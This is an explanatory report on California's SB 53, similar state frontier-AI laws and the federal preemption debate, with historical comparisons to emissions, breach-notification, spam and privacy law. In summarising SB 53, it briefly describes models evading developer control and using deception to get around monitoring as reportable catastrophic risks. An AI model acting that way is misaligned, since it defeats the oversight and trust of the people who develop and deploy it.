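# State frontier-AI laws and federal preemption in the United States: should California's SB 53 be copied or replaced?

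## How power over AI is divided between the states and Congress

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models in the United States. Legislators call these frontier models and usually define them by the computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Three states have passed laws on the catastrophic risks such models might pose, meaning events on the scale of dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage. California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois SB 315) in July 2026. All three laws require the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit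 catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents. Congress has passed no general statute on the subject.

A company that trains one model and sells it in all fifty states has to follow three similar state laws but no federal equivalent. States can pass these laws without federal permission because they have a general power, called the police power, to protect public health, safety and welfare. Congress can override state laws, but people disagree about whether it should and, if so, how far it should go.

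### Copy, replace or build on

When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, his office said the law filled a gap left by the federal government and called it "a model for the nation to follow" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that SB 53 regulates, also support state laws of this kind, but with different aims. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and then backed successively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, a strategy that the legal news site Terms.Law (2026) calls a ratchet. OpenAI wants the states to converge. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), urged states to pass laws "that mirror one another" until they amount to a national standard in practice, which Congress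 could then adopt. He calls this "reverse federalism" and warns against "policy creep". The two strategies overlap somewhat, since Lehane considers independent audits essential, and Illinois added those to what California had begun.

In November 2025, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF 2026). According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House's March 2026 legislative framework would bar states from regulating AI development because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Lehane argues that only federal experts have the classified access and the resources to test the most advanced models.

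A federal law that replaces state AI laws could still be strict. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Such a law would be much stricter than anything in SB 53. Much of the argument is about how strict a national rule should be, which supporting one doesn't settle.

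The third answer, held mostly by consumer groups, civil-liberties groups and Democrats, is a federal minimum that leaves states free to demand more. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), written for the liberal Center for American Progress, Nicole Alvarez argued that Congress should set such a minimum because states can respond faster to new harms and their experiments show what works. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had co-sponsored the leading House bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, came to support a version of this in November 2026. She called for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones.

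These camps overlap. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the California law would make a poor national rule, in part because it has no means of verifying what companies report. Newsom had said that the bill "does a little, not enough". If that is right, copying SB 53 in a second or third state does some good, but writing it into federal law and forbidding states to go further could make a weak rule harder to strengthen. Similarly, in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought a House draft from June 2026 was the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had proposed, but still judged it net-negative as written because it would preempt so much state law.

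### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to apply it over any contrary state law. When federal law displaces state law under this clause, it is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides preemption into express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, and implied preemption, where courts infer the displacement from the statute's structure and purpose.

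The federal meat inspection statute is an example of express preemption. It forbids states to impose requirements on slaughterhouses "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that this clause displaced a set of California slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the state and federal rules. The Court has read similar wording in other statutes to allow state requirements that match the federal ones in substance, even where the state adds its own remedy, such as damages. Under such a clause, a state can copy and enforce the federal rule but cannot impose different or additional requirements.

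Conflict preemption, which is implied, has two forms. One is impossibility, which arises when no one can comply with both federal and state law. If federal law forbade the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbade the sale of avocados with less than 8%, no grower could lawfully sell avocados in that state, and federal law would override the state rule. The three frontier-AI laws are unlikely to create such a conflict. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, all three let developers meet certain state duties by complying with an equivalent or stricter federal standard.

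The other form of conflict arises when a state law is an obstacle to Congress's purposes, and the outcome of these cases is much harder to predict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs claimed that a car without a driver's airbag was negligently designed. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, and the Supreme Court held that the state claim would defeat that choice. An AI company could similarly argue that if Congress deliberately chose a light rule, a stricter state rule frustrates that choice, whether or not the statute contains a preemption clause. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called on the Court to abandon this reasoning, but theirs was a minority view as of the Congressional Research Service's 2023 primer.

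Field preemption is broader still, because where federal regulation occupies a whole field, states may not add even rules that agree with it. The standard example is nuclear safety, where a state cannot set its own radiation-safety standards for a reactor. But in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that blocked new nuclear plants until there was somewhere to put the spent fuel, because the state's reasons were economic, not safety-related. The Court has also held that a detailed federal scheme is not enough by itself to show that Congress meant to occupy a field.

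When it is unclear whether a federal law preempts state law, judges sometimes presume that it leaves the states' police power intact unless Congress's purpose to override it is "clear and manifest". Courts apply this presumption inconsistently, and since a 2016 Supreme Court decision, most appeals courts that have considered the question have stopped applying it to statutes with an express preemption clause, so neither side in the AI debate can rely on it to make up for a badly drafted bill.

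Much of the debate in Congress uses two simpler terms, "floor" and "ceiling". A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. Federal law on gift cards works this way, since a state may give buyers more protection than Congress did. A federal ceiling forbids states to demand more. For example, when a federal safety standard covers some aspect of a car's performance, a state may keep its own standard for that aspect only if the two are identical. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who used these terms to object that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

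If Congress sets a floor, someone has to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. For telephone billing, Congress gave that job to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and barred it from finding a state law inconsistent with the federal one if the state law protects consumers better. The comparison would be harder for frontier AI. If the federal law required audits and a state law required none but demanded faster incident reports, it isn't obvious how an agency or a court should rank the two. Broadband Breakfast lists this issue among the open questions about Trahan's proposal.

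Congress can also limit an override in time. A moratorium is a temporary ban on making or enforcing state laws, and Congress may impose one without setting a federal standard in their place. A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date. Alvarez notes that the Internet Tax Freedom Act used both to stop states from taxing internet access for a limited period. She considers this moratorium reasonable because it covered one well-defined activity, and contrasts it with a failed 2025 proposal to suspend most state AI laws for five or ten years. The June 2026 House draft would have combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

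Finally, a savings clause lists the state laws that a federal statute is meant to leave in place. The clause in the federal boat-safety statute keeps manufacturers liable at common law even if they meet the federal standards. In 2002 the Supreme Court relied partly on that clause when it held that the statute did not displace an injured family's claims. The car-safety statute in *Geier* had a similar clause, but it did not save the airbag claim. The Court agreed that Congress had not expressly displaced the claim, then held that federal law displaced it by implication. A legislator who accepts a preemption bill because of its list of exceptions therefore takes some risk that courts will find the listed laws displaced anyway.

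### Why an executive order is not enough

Only a federal statute, or a regulation that an agency issues under a power Congress gave it, can preempt state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. In December 2025, Trump signed one that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and directed several agencies to look for ways to supersede those laws. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the order cannot itself preempt state laws because it is neither a statute nor an authorized regulation.

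A federal agency has only the powers Congress gave it. For example, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) may set aside state rules that prevent a company from offering telecommunications services. In the executive order, the president asked the FCC to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override state law but, as Ropes & Gray observes, did not explain how a power over telecommunications would extend to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has an even weaker claim to this power. In July 2026 it sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as "impliedly preempted" by the federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law at all.

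Someone has to raise preemption in court before it can block a state law. A company can raise it as a defense when the state enforces the law, or ask a judge for an injunction beforehand, and the federal government can sue the state directly. Until a court rules against the state, companies have to comply. Separately, under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down state laws that unduly burden interstate commerce where Congress has not acted. At the end of November 2026, no federal statute overrode the state AI laws, and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois all stood.

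### Two things called a patchwork

Opponents of state regulation usually describe it as a patchwork, meaning that the laws differ so much that a company must comply with each state's separately. The patchwork includes both the three frontier-AI laws, which address catastrophic risk and apply to a few very large developers, and a much larger number of state laws about ordinary uses of AI. Connecticut requires employers to tell job applicants when they are dealing with an AI system, and California legislators worked in 2026 on a bill to stop employers from relying solely on AI to dismiss workers, according to Fortune (2026). Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes shortly before elections, and Utah has extended its child-abuse-imagery law to AI-generated pictures. Other states regulate chatbots, the use of AI in medical decisions, or the data that companies collect for AI systems.

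The dispute over copying or replacing SB 53 concerns state frontier-AI laws, but other state AI laws matter too because federal preemption proposals have often covered both. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported an estimate by Public Citizen, a consumer group, that the failed 2025 moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars. Many senators and governors who had no strong view on frontier models had reason to care about those laws.

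A federal bill could not cleanly separate state laws on catastrophic AI risk from other state AI laws by whom they regulate. When SB 53 passed, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote that most state AI laws regulate deployers, the businesses that use AI tools on customers or employees, while SB 53 regulates the developers who build the models. But Connecticut, Washington and Utah also regulate developers, requiring them to embed data in AI-generated images and video so that viewers can tell where they came from. Those requirements have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but a federal ban on state regulation of AI developers would probably block them too.

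In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower preemption bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in only three areas, all tied to catastrophic risk from frontier models: transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. A savings clause would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and the states' own purchasing rules. A bank that uses AI to screen applicants in twenty states would still have to follow those states' rules, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have freed it from most state AI rules without giving the public any federal protection.

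## What happened when other states copied California, or Congress overrode it, before AI

States had been copying California's laws for decades before SB 53, and in 2003 Congress overrode a California law about two weeks before it was due to take effect. Four earlier disputes, over car exhaust, stolen personal data, spam and consumer privacy, give some idea of what happens in the ten or twenty years after states copy a California law or Congress preempts it.

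Companies sometimes follow California's rule everywhere, because a separate product or procedure for one state would cost them more than applying the strictest rule to all fifty. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's influence on car standards. It requires a market too large for companies to abandon, a strict rule that the state can enforce, and companies that find it expensive or impossible to treat Californians differently from everyone else. The four cases differ a lot on this last condition.

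### Vehicle emissions

California regulated car exhaust before the federal government did, and by 1965 federal officials feared that other states would write their own rules. According to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), James Quigley, an assistant secretary in the federal health department, asked senators to imagine designing engines for one law in Delaware, another in Maryland and a third in Pennsylvania. "You would go out of your mind," he told them. In 1967, with several states preparing standards, Congress barred every state except California from setting emission standards for new cars.

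California must still obtain a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency before it can enforce a new vehicle-emissions standard, and its standards must be at least as strict as the federal ones. The state has obtained more than 50 waivers, according to TransportPolicy.net's *US: Section 177 States*. In 1977, through section 177 of the Clean Air Act, Congress allowed other states with approved air-quality plans to adopt California's standards in place of the federal ones. Their standards must be identical to California's, and carmakers must get two years' notice.

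A state that wants cleaner cars, such as New York, can keep the federal standard or adopt California's, but it cannot set its own limit. In 1990 Congress also barred states that adopt California's standard from restricting the sale of cars that California has certified, and from taking any action that would have the effect of creating a "third vehicle", meaning a car different from the California-certified one (U.S. Code, 2001). A carmaker therefore never has to build more than two versions of a model, however many states adopt California's standard, and once enough have, it may prefer to build only the stricter version.

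By 2024, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. The Congressional Research Service (2024) cites an estimate by California that the state and those following its standards accounted for more than 40% of new light-duty vehicle registrations in 2023.

Even when a state must copy California's rules exactly, people can dispute which rules it has to copy. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. v. NYS Dept. of Env. Cons* (1993), carmakers sued New York in federal court because it had adopted California's vehicle standards without California's clean-fuel rules. They argued that this made New York's rules different from California's and would in effect create a third vehicle, distinct from the California and federal versions.

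The drawback of this arrangement is that only California can experiment, so a state with a better idea has to persuade California to try it first. The arrangement also depends on California's federal waiver. Alvarez wrote in November 2025 that a waiver had backed the state's clean-car and clean-truck programs "until recently", and that more than a dozen other states had adopted them. Since section 177 lets states copy only standards that have a waiver, the federal government can take a standard away from all of these states by withdrawing California's waiver.

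### Data-breach notification

From July 2003, California's *SB 1386* (2002) required companies doing business in the state to tell residents when an unauthorized person had obtained their personal data. Other states copied the law, with no federal framework to keep their versions uniform.

Few people outside California noticed its breach-notification law until February 2005, when ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold information about consumers, disclosed that criminals had obtained records on nearly 145,000 people. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005), the company at first notified only the 35,000 who lived in California. It notified the others after pressure from state attorneys general, 19 of them by Pew's count and 38 according to Greenberg's *Right to know*. Claims Journal (2007) reported that ChoicePoint then used the California law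 as its guide for notices across the country.

The California effect clearly failed in ChoicePoint's first response. A company that knows its customers' addresses can comply with a notification law one state at a time, and ChoicePoint did. It extended the notices nationwide only after bad publicity and pressure from officials, and legislators then made such notices compulsory. By Greenberg's count, 22 states passed breach laws in 2005 alone. Alabama's governor signed the fiftieth in 2018, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Alabama Governor Signs Data Breach Notification Law* (2018).

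State copies of California's data breach notification law varied from the start. *Six States Enact Personal Information Security Breach Notification Laws* (2005), a review by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, found that Washington State's law closely tracked California's, while Georgia's applied only to data brokers such as ChoicePoint and Indiana's only to state agencies. *All 50 States Now Have Data Breach Notification Laws* (Kolodner, Mukhi and colleagues, 2018) described statutes that mostly shared a structure but differed on significant points, including what counts as a breach. Congress has never replaced the state laws with a general federal one, though it has passed notification rules for particular sectors such as health care.

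*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) was the first attempt to test statistically whether the laws worked. States had adopted them at different times, so the researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. They used the identity thefts that consumers in each state reported to the FTC in each half-year from 2002 to 2009, 800 observations in all. Their regression controlled for lasting differences between states, such as Arizona's high rate, and for nationwide changes, income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. They estimated that adopting a law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

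That estimate is uncertain. In an earlier draft, Romanosky and colleagues estimated a 5.7% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. When they measured thefts per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the effect was only marginally significant. They found no evidence that stricter laws reduced identity theft more. The FTC data did not separate thefts by cause, so the researchers had to assume that the laws affected only thefts that began with a breach. A notification law might also prompt more victims to report, which would hide some of its benefit. The researchers tried to correct for this by counting how often local newspapers mentioned identity theft. They could not judge the laws by counting breaches instead, because many breaches came to light only once the laws forced companies to disclose them.

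Later researchers disagree. Greenwood and Vaaler, in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023), found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, or in the misuse of data afterwards, and suggested that a single federal law might do better. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, returned to identity-theft reports, using data up to 2020. Kesari compared reports in each state that passed a law with those in a weighted mix of states without one, chosen to match the state's earlier record. A basic notification law reduced reports by about 5.6%, close to the 2011 result. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced them by 9.6%, and closing a loophole for encrypted data reduced them by 11.5%. Where companies had to disclose even breaches they judged low-risk, reports rose by 4.9%.

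States often added the stronger provisions later, by amending the basic law. Kesari therefore argues that any federal breach law should be a floor. A federal ceiling set at California's original requirements would have blocked the additions that, on these estimates, did the most good. The case for a floor depends on those estimates, and the method behind them has weaknesses, including a short run of data before the first laws. The estimates also conflict with an earlier regression study on whether the encryption rules help or hurt.

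Kesari also suggests that the laws may have had smaller effects in states that acted late, because companies had already changed their practices nationwide to comply with the early adopters' laws. If so, the California effect operated to some extent after ChoicePoint, and studies that compare states understate what the laws achieved.

### Spam

In 2003 California passed SB 186, which would have barred companies from sending advertising email to Californians without their consent or an existing business relationship. A lawyer for Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, called it a model the whole country should adopt.

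SB 186 might have affected email marketing across the country anyway. An email address does not usually reveal where its owner lives, so marketers could not limit their compliance to California as ChoicePoint had limited its notices. *Spam Gets Canned* (Archie, 2003) describes how they lobbied Congress to preempt at least the most disruptive parts of SB 186 before it was due to take effect on 1 January 2004. President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December 2003.

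The Act lets a company email anyone until that person asks it to stop. It also requires accurate sender information and a postal address. More than 35 states had anti-spam laws by then, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *New Federal Anti-Spam Law* (2004), and the Act displaced them except where they banned falsity or deception. It therefore replaced California's rule on consent to marketing email with a weaker one that states could not strengthen.

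The Act required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to report on how well the law was working. *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) was largely favorable. FTC staff had tested 100 leading online merchants and found that all offered a way to opt out and 89% honored the request. The agency also concluded that preemption had given businesses a single set of rules for national campaigns. A representative of California's attorney general objected that the Act had deprived states of remedies that were easier to obtain under their own laws. Less spam was reaching inboxes, but the agency attributed that to better filtering technology.

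Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, took about 2 million spam messages that bait addresses had received between 1998 and 2008 and tested whether the monthly trend changed when the Act took effect. The Act had no observable effect on the amount of spam or on the number of messages that appeared to come from the United States. Compliance with two of the three legal requirements he tested did not change, and compliance with the third fell. The Act took effect nationwide on the same day, so Kigerl had no unregulated states for comparison, and one archive of bait addresses may not resemble ordinary inboxes. A larger sample running to 2013, which the London School of Economics (2015) described on its blog, suggested that prosecutions and fines deterred spammers, but the start of the Act again had no obvious effect.

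These results don't show that SB 186 would have worked better. Spammers who hid behind other people's infected computers and ignored a federal opt-out rule would probably have ignored a state consent rule too. Californians did lose protection from companies that obey the law, such as the merchants in the FTC's test, which could now email them without asking first. The FTC recommended no changes to the Act.

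### Consumer privacy

Congress has not managed to do the same for consumer privacy. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 lets residents see the data that a company holds about them, demand its deletion and stop its sale. By 2025 roughly twenty states had general privacy laws. No provision like section 177 required the later states to match California, and most followed the pattern of Virginia's 2021 law instead. Virginia exempts employees' data, which California covers, and leaves enforcement to its attorney general, while California has a dedicated privacy agency. But Virginia requires consent before a company processes sensitive data, whereas California gives people a right to limit its use.

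The California effect was partial. Microsoft announced in 2019 that it would extend the law's core rights to customers nationwide, but other companies offered them only to residents of states that required them. Businesses also complained about the cost of following so many laws.

Two federal bills would have replaced much of this state law. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act passed a House committee in 2022 by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached a floor vote. Nancy Pelosi of California, then Speaker, objected that it did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had. In 2024 the same committee cancelled its vote on the American Privacy Rights Act. The disputes over the bills included preemption, whether individuals could sue and, in 2024, the removal of civil-rights provisions.

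Alvarez notes that both bills would have preempted only some state privacy laws, and Kesari points out that the 2022 bill expressly spared breach-notification laws. California's defenders still opposed a partial override. Alvarez puts much of the blame on companies, which she says often opposed the privacy bills that would have given them the uniform rules they now ask for. Timing probably mattered too, because by 2022 Californians had been using their privacy rights for two years and had an agency to defend them, whereas the law Congress overrode in 2003 had not yet protected anyone.

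### How closely frontier AI resembles these cases

The argument that state laws impose a ruinous patchwork is weaker for frontier AI than it was for breach notification or privacy. About a dozen companies train frontier models, and the heaviest duties in SB 53 fall on companies with more than $500 million a year in revenue. Far more companies hold personal data or send marketing email, and many of those are small. In this respect the closest match is the car industry, where a few large manufacturers each design an expensive product for the whole country.

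But copying a state law has a different effect on cars than on AI models. When New York adopted California's standards, they began to apply to cars sold in New York, which California could not regulate. An AI developer trains a model once and protects its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, with one security program, so security measures taken to comply with California's law protect the model everywhere. The California effect should therefore be strong for security and for the testing that a safety framework describes. If SB 53 already reaches all of these companies, an identical law in a second state adds another enforcer but changes little about how they build and protect their models. Most of the change comes from new requirements the second state adds, such as the independent audits in Illinois SB 315. A rule like section 177 would have kept the laws uniform by forbidding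 Illinois to add those audits.

A developer can vary its paperwork by state more easily than its security, but it could still have to send different reports about the same incident to different officials, as companies do after a data breach. Congress could remove that burden by standardizing the forms and deadlines without limiting states' substantive requirements.

Breach notices also let people protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit after a thief gets their Social Security number. People can do almost nothing when they learn that a thief has a model's weights, so the benefit of a frontier-AI incident report depends on officials who understand it and have the power to act. Kesari's larger estimate for laws that require notice to a regulator is mildly encouraging, though Kesari could not determine why those laws did better.

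CAN-SPAM's failure to reduce spam is a poor guide to whether a federal frontier-AI law would work. Spammers were anonymous and often abroad, while regulators know who the large American developers are. The merchants in the FTC's test are a better comparison, and most of them complied. A federal law would probably change what developers do, so it matters more whether Congress sets the requirements above or below those of the states.

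The politics look more like those of privacy law. SB 53 was already in force when House members drafted a federal replacement in June 2026, so Californians in Congress have a state law to defend, though one of them, Obernolte, would rather override it.

Researchers will not be able to evaluate the frontier laws the way Romanosky and colleagues evaluated breach notification laws. That study needed states without a law, thousands of thefts to count, and victims whose state was known. SB 53 affects how the same dozen companies behave everywhere, and the disasters it is meant to prevent are rare or have never happened. Researchers will have to look instead at what developers publish and report, and at whether their security improves.

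## 2024 to September 2025: how California arrived at SB 53 and what it requires

SB 53 was California's second attempt at a frontier-AI law. The first, SB 1047, would have made developers take specific precautions and pay penalties if their models did serious harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to describe the precautions they have chosen and follow them. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills.

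### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer would have needed a safety protocol before training such a model, including cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and an outside auditor would have checked its compliance. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and updated the list of covered models. If a model caused a death, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offense.

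Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Several prominent California Democrats in Congress also voiced concerns, The Hill reported.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when it was not used in a high-risk setting. But he was open to state regulation, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, as long as it rested on evidence. Senator Scott Wiener replied in a statement from his office that the veto left developers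 with no binding restrictions, and that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

### The expert report

Newsom asked three people to lead a study of what California should do instead: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Because developers know the most about their own models, the state should require them to disclose how they assess and limit risks, and outsiders should be able to check those disclosures.

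The group's main evidence that companies disclosed too little was a 2024 index of 14 major developers. For openness, they scored an average of 47% on their models' risks and 31% on what they did to reduce those risks. On security, the report singled out model weights. Outsiders could not tell whether leading developers protected them with basic measures such as access controls and systems for detecting insider threats. The report also cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

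Bommasani and colleagues called transparency "often insufficient" without some means of verification, and discussed the criticism that it can become "transparency washing", in which companies publish more but change nothing. They therefore favored risk assessments by independent third parties and legal protection for outside researchers, because some companies threaten in their terms of service to ban researchers for testing models. They also recommended stronger whistleblower protection and a system for reporting serious incidents, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They warned against using company size to decide which developers to cover, since a small firm can build a powerful model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. They urged states to harmonize their rules so that developers would not have to repeat compliance work.

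### How the bill grew and shrank

When Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025, it was largely a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). He was waiting for the experts' report, and Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* quotes him as "closely monitoring" their work. In July, a few weeks after the report appeared, he added requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, presented these additions as writing the report's recommendations into law.

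The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then made the bill stricter. The amendments set out in its July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), would have required yearly independent audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. The maximum penalty was $10 million, for a company that knowingly and repeatedly created a serious danger. The committee passed the bill by 10 votes to 0.

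In August, OpenAI proposed to Newsom that California treat a company as complying with state law if it followed federal or international safety frameworks (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Trade groups asked for many changes to the bill.

The amendments of 5 September conceded much to the bill's critics. They removed the audits and whistleblower protection for contractors, cut the maximum penalty to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. The changes were so extensive that the bill had to return to the committee for another hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Anthropic supported the amended bill and said in its letter to the committee that it preferred disclosure to the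 "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. After the signing, Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

### Which companies and which risks SB 53 covers

The enacted text, reproduced in the AI-law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the usual threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model. The total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

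Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for focusing only on the biggest models. SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold and adds a test of company size, which his experts had advised against. The veto therefore changed developers' obligations much more than it changed which developers are covered. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller developers might eventually pose catastrophic risks and that a further law might then be needed. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

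A catastrophic risk, under SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
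- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The July draft had set the threshold at 100 victims, so the final law is stricter on this point. It is narrower on cyberattacks. The draft covered models that "conduct or assist in" an attack, while the final text covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack that people plan and direct with a model's help therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. The definition also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and losses in share value.

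### What developers must publish and report

Every large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the statute. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it reviews those assessments and measures before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights against theft by employees or outsiders, the response to critical safety incidents, and the internal governance meant to ensure that these processes are carried out. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

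When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller developer's report only has to give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all of this in its system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

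A report at release would miss dangers that appear while a company is still using a model internally. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets. The July draft would have required companies to publish these assessments, but the final law keeps them confidential.

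All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report incidents. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents: harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes; death or injury caused by loss of control of a model; death or injury resulting from unauthorized access to a model's weights, or from their theft or alteration; and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

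The condition on weight theft leaves a large gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and quietly studied them, SB 53 would not require the company to tell anyone, because nobody would have been hurt yet. The July draft counted any unauthorized access to the weights as an incident.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and the legislature an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

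### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish such an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report the concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. Once they show that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation.

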